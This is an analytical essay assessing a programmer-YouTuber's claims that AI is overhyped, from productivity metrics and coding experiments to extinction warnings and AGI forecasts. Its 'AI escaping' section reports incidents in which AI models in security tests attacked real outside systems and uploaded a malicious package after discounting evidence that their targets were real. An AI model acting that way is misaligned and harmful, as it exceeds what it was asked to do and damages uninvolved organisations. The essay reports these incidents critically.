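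In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The result shows that models with top benchmark scores could still fall short of what one small employer expects from its staff. It doesn't show how either model would do as a developer, because much of Epoch's work isn't programming.

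## Why does he think AI claims are inflated?

Brown thinks many claims about AI are inflated because companies and investors gain from impressive numbers, journalists repeat them, and few people check later whether they were true. He makes this argument about programmer productivity figures, predictions of human-level AI, and warnings that AI could kill everyone.

### How he would measure productivity

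In March 2025, JPMorgan's global chief information officer, Lori Beer, said that a coding assistant built by the bank had made tens of thousands of its software engineers 10% to 20% more productive. Brown replied that after 35 years in the job he still didn't know how to measure a programmer's efficiency. He did say what a measurement would have to include:

efficiency = (tasks accomplished − technical debt incurred) / time elapsed

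Technical debt is the extra work that hasty or poor code creates later. A programmer who pastes the same discount calculation into five pages of a shop's website finishes sooner, but whoever changes the discount next year has to find and edit all five copies.

In an invented example, a team finishes 10 tasks in 10 days and creates 2 tasks' worth of debt, so it scores (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8. With an AI assistant, it finishes 12 tasks in the same time but creates 5 tasks' worth of debt, so its score falls to 0.7. A manager who counts only finished tasks would report a 20% gain, although efficiency has fallen by 12.5%. The score would improve only if the new debt stayed below 4 tasks' worth.

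Debt is the hard part to measure. In theory, a company could trace every bug to the code that caused it and add up the time spent on repairs, but Brown had never seen anyone seriously try. He argued that JPMorgan couldn't have done it, because its engineers hadn't used the assistant long enough for all the bugs to surface. He concluded that the bank's figure was most likely "investor-directed happy talk", like BP's statement that AI meant it needed 70% fewer coders.

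The argument about timing is sound, so JPMorgan couldn't have known its engineers' efficiency in Brown's sense. But it doesn't show that the figure was meant for investors. Beer may have believed the figure, or wanted more of the bank's staff to use the tool.

Brown's formula also counts all debt as work that somebody will have to do, but nobody has to maintain a throwaway prototype, even if its code is terrible. And he is inconsistent about whose measurements to trust. He dismissed an article by Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, for defining technical debt as whatever its own product reports. But much of his evidence that AI creates debt comes from GitClear, which also sells code analysis.

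Brown predicted that companies relying heavily on AI-generated code would build up a lot of technical debt but might never admit it. That makes the prediction hard to test, because it is consistent with companies either admitting the debt or staying silent.

### What experiments found about speed

Controlled experiments are better evidence than a company's announcement because researchers can compare similar programmers or tasks with and without AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the estimate was imprecise. This result supports gains of the size JPMorgan reported, but the trials measured only output, so Brown could still object that they leave out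 technical debt.

In an experiment METR published in July 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This strongly supports Brown's distrust of productivity figures, because a company that asks its programmers how much AI helped could report a gain when there was a loss.

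The slowdown may not have lasted. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up, in which developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett, Hagatulah and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the debt in Brown's formula. Programmers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without, and the assistant cut the median time by about 31%. Other programmers then extended the resulting code without AI, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long this took. The AI users therefore left no measurable extra debt on this task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true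 of large projects, where Brown expects near-identical solutions to pile up over years.

### The 95% claim and the survival test

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. In March 2025, he said that AI had written 95% of the code at about a quarter of the firm's current start-ups. Brown took this to mean that the founders had used an editor in which a language model completes their code as they type. He said he didn't know if Tan meant this, but it was the most plausible explanation he could think of. A founder could choose what every line should do, let the model finish most of them, and truthfully report a figure like that.

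Brown thought the percentage hardly mattered, because writing code fast doesn't show that the code is any good. He proposed looking at how many of the companies survive instead. Slightly more than half of Y Combinator's companies are still going after 10 years, and he guessed that fewer of this group would last that long. As an early sign, he linked to a story about a Y Combinator partner who vibe coded and proudly launched a recipe app that gave users a recipe for cyanide ice cream.

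Survival is harder to exaggerate than the share of code written by AI, but the full result won't be known until about 2035. Survival is also a crude test, since start-ups often fail because nobody wants the product, and one with awful code can survive if customers need it badly enough. Tan said these start-ups were growing faster than any earlier group, which is evidence against Brown's guess, although Tan has an obvious interest in saying so.

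### How a claim spreads

Brown's account of hype begins with people who have something to sell or fund. Avlok Kohli, the chief executive of AngelList, which helps start-ups raise money, said on an investing podcast that every software company is now an AI company. Brown did not doubt that it looked that way to an investor. But most of the reposts he saw left out the investing context, turning a remark about what investors fund into a claim about the whole software industry.

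Brown saw similar hype in the headlines about the agent Manus, some of which linked it to human-level AI. He refused to link to them and instead recommended a hands-on test in *MIT Technology Review*. The reviewer found that Manus gave better results than a ChatGPT research tool on two of three tasks, but was much slower and could crash often.

Brown thinks AI publicity follows "the same B.S. playbook" as cryptocurrency and often involves the same people. As an example, he compared passages from a 2022 guide to crypto by Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, with Roose's 2025 column on AGI. Roose wrote in 2022 that until recently people outside San Francisco could go weeks without hearing about crypto, and in 2025 that few people outside the Bay Area had heard of AGI. Both times, Roose presented himself as someone who had come round to the technology after looking closely, and predicted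 that it would transform society.

The resemblance is a fair reason to give Roose's enthusiasm less weight, but it is poor evidence about AI, because a journalist can tell the same story about a technology that fails and one that succeeds. Anyone can test a coding agent without relying on Roose by giving it a broken program and seeing whether the agent fixes it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a good test of this account. The technologist Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and more than 10,000 bots joined within two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called it the "very early stages of singularity", where singularity means the point at which AI outruns human control. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported on the site, whose agents, according to the headline, had started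 a religion and were plotting to overthrow humans.

Much of this was less remarkable than it looked. *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) points out that a person has to give each agent access to the site, and *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) adds that people also write the prompts that tell the bots how to behave. Some of the "bots" seem to have been people posing as bots. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, screenshots that had impressed Andrej Karpathy, before he turned against the site, were fake.

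Musk's remark fits Brown's account well, because Musk gains if people think AI is about to take off. A financial motive isn't needed to explain Karpathy's mistake, because people also spread claims that excite them. The press also did some of the correcting. Huamani's article opened with a warning that some people appeared to be posing as AI, despite its alarming headline. Platformer argued against dismissing the site entirely, because the agents were swapping instructions and had reportedly negotiated a car purchase, although some of the claims were impossible to verify.

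### Does a motive make a claim false?

In February 2025, Brown discussed a BBC study that found AI chatbots bad at summarising news. He noted that the BBC would rather people read its own stories, but wrote that this "doesn't make them wrong". A week later, he praised the network company Cisco for publishing a report on hackers who had broken into telecoms firms. He added that somebody else needed to check, because Cisco had an interest in not finding faults in its own products.

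This is a sensible way to treat a source with a stake in the claim, and it is more rigorous than what he did with JPMorgan. The bank may have wanted to please investors, which is a reason to ask for its data but doesn't show that the engineers were no faster.

Brown has incentives too. His debunking of Devin is by far his most watched video, and many of his viewers are programmers who would like to hear that AI won't take their jobs. In April 2025, he was interviewing experienced developers about how he might help them start software businesses, which gave him another reason to keep their trust.

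But scepticism doesn't always bring him a large audience. His attack on AI "doomers" had about 36,000 views (Internet of Bugs, 2025), a small fraction of the Devin video's total. He has also told his viewers unwelcome things, such as that OpenAI's o1 had changed their profession. His incentives, like the BBC's, are a reason to check his evidence, and he showed enough of it in the Devin video for viewers to do so.

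### Warnings of extinction

Brown thinks frightening claims about AI can also be a form of publicity. In late 2025, he criticised an episode about AI from the science channel SciShow, presented by Hank Green and sponsored by Control AI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. He then extended this criticism to two more science channels in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. In the video's description, he asks whether such channels are acting as "the PR arm for the AI industry" and calls the theory of extinction by AI "unsupported nonsense". Brown argues that technology executives prefer people to worry about a science-fiction apocalypse because it draws attention away from disinformation, unemployment and human rights abuses.

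The "doomer" video made a similar case. Its chapters compare AI with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and its sources contrast asteroids with airline safety. The contrast seems to be that an asteroid could kill everyone, while work on air safety prevents deaths that would otherwise happen. Brown's examples of present harm include chatbots posing as therapists and a man jailed after the New York police's facial recognition system wrongly identified him.

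He also disputes SciShow's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. Physicists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The first neural networks date from the 1940s, so by those dates nuclear weapons developed far faster than AI. The comparison depends on where each history starts, though. Modern AI is only 14 years old if counted from the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

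Brown's strongest complaint is that the SciShow episode quoted a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction but left out a 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI, which also covers disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights. He lists Nobel laureates who signed only the 2025 call, including the chemist Jennifer Doudna and the economist Daron Acemoglu. But the call also includes a warning that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and become increasingly hard to control, so their signatures are weak evidence for the view that such fears are propaganda.

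Control AI's position doesn't fit his description well either. He accuses the channels of spreading the myth that nobody can stop or regulate AI, but Control AI wants binding rules for the most powerful systems and argues that extinction is avoidable if people act.

Some powerful people in the industry want the warnings to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed heated rhetoric from "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. If fear of extinction were simply good publicity for OpenAI, Lehane would have little reason to complain about it.

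Brown's suspicion has some basis, because the heads of several AI companies signed the 2023 statement, and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on extinction risk, was an early investor in Anthropic. A warning that a product could end the world also makes the product sound powerful. But the industry has reasons both to promote the warning and to play it down, so we can't judge whether the warning is true from the industry's interests.

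### AI "escaping"

Events in 2026 tested Brown's dismissal of AI "escaping" and his greater fear of malicious or incompetent people.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

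Brown was right to worry about incompetence, because people had told the models to attack something and then failed to isolate them. The stories he was mocking were about models copying themselves to avoid shutdown, which did not happen in any of the four incidents.

He was wrong to treat harm from a model's own conduct as too far-fetched to worry about. The models attacked real organisations without being asked to, despite having evidence that the targets were real. The incidents also show the limits of the remark about Moltbook that agents do only what they are prompted to do. A prompt sets the goal, but the agent chooses many of the steps, and some can do unintended damage.

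### Seventy years to AGI

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, a paper Brown welcomed in March 2025, measures intelligence by how many failed attempts a system makes before it finds a solution. It estimates how large a model would need to be to handle general tasks reliably. It concludes that, with current techniques, the chips to run such a model would cost about 40 million times Apple's market value, and hardware would need about 70 years to catch up.

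This puts AGI at about 2095, but only if progress depends on making the same kind of model bigger. A better training method, or an agent that can run its code and correct its own mistakes, could make the calculation irrelevant. Brown also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a good reason to doubt that size alone will be enough, but it doesn't imply that AGI is decades away, because the respondents could expect new approaches to succeed sooner.

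Forecasts made in 2026 give much earlier dates, though they define the milestone differently. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with excellent prediction records, assuming it happens this century. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The same group wrote the scenario "AI 2027", which Brown cited in his attack on "doomers".

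These forecasts could all be wrong, and the gap of more than 20 years between them shows how uncertain the date is. But even the cautious one is about 45 years earlier than the date Brown found persuasive. The paper's mathematics was rigorous, but it relied on an assumption that the next breakthrough could overturn.

Revenue is a more immediate test of the comparison with crypto, because it shows whether customers will pay for the product. OpenAI's sales were running at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A columnist's enthusiasm alone doesn't explain that much spending on coding tools and chatbots. But OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted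 losses widen* (2026).

Even OpenAI's revenue figure went through a cycle Brown would recognise. In September, news outlets widely reported that the company was bringing in $70 billion a year. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Axios (2026) later explained that somebody had adjusted the number upward to count sales through partners in full.
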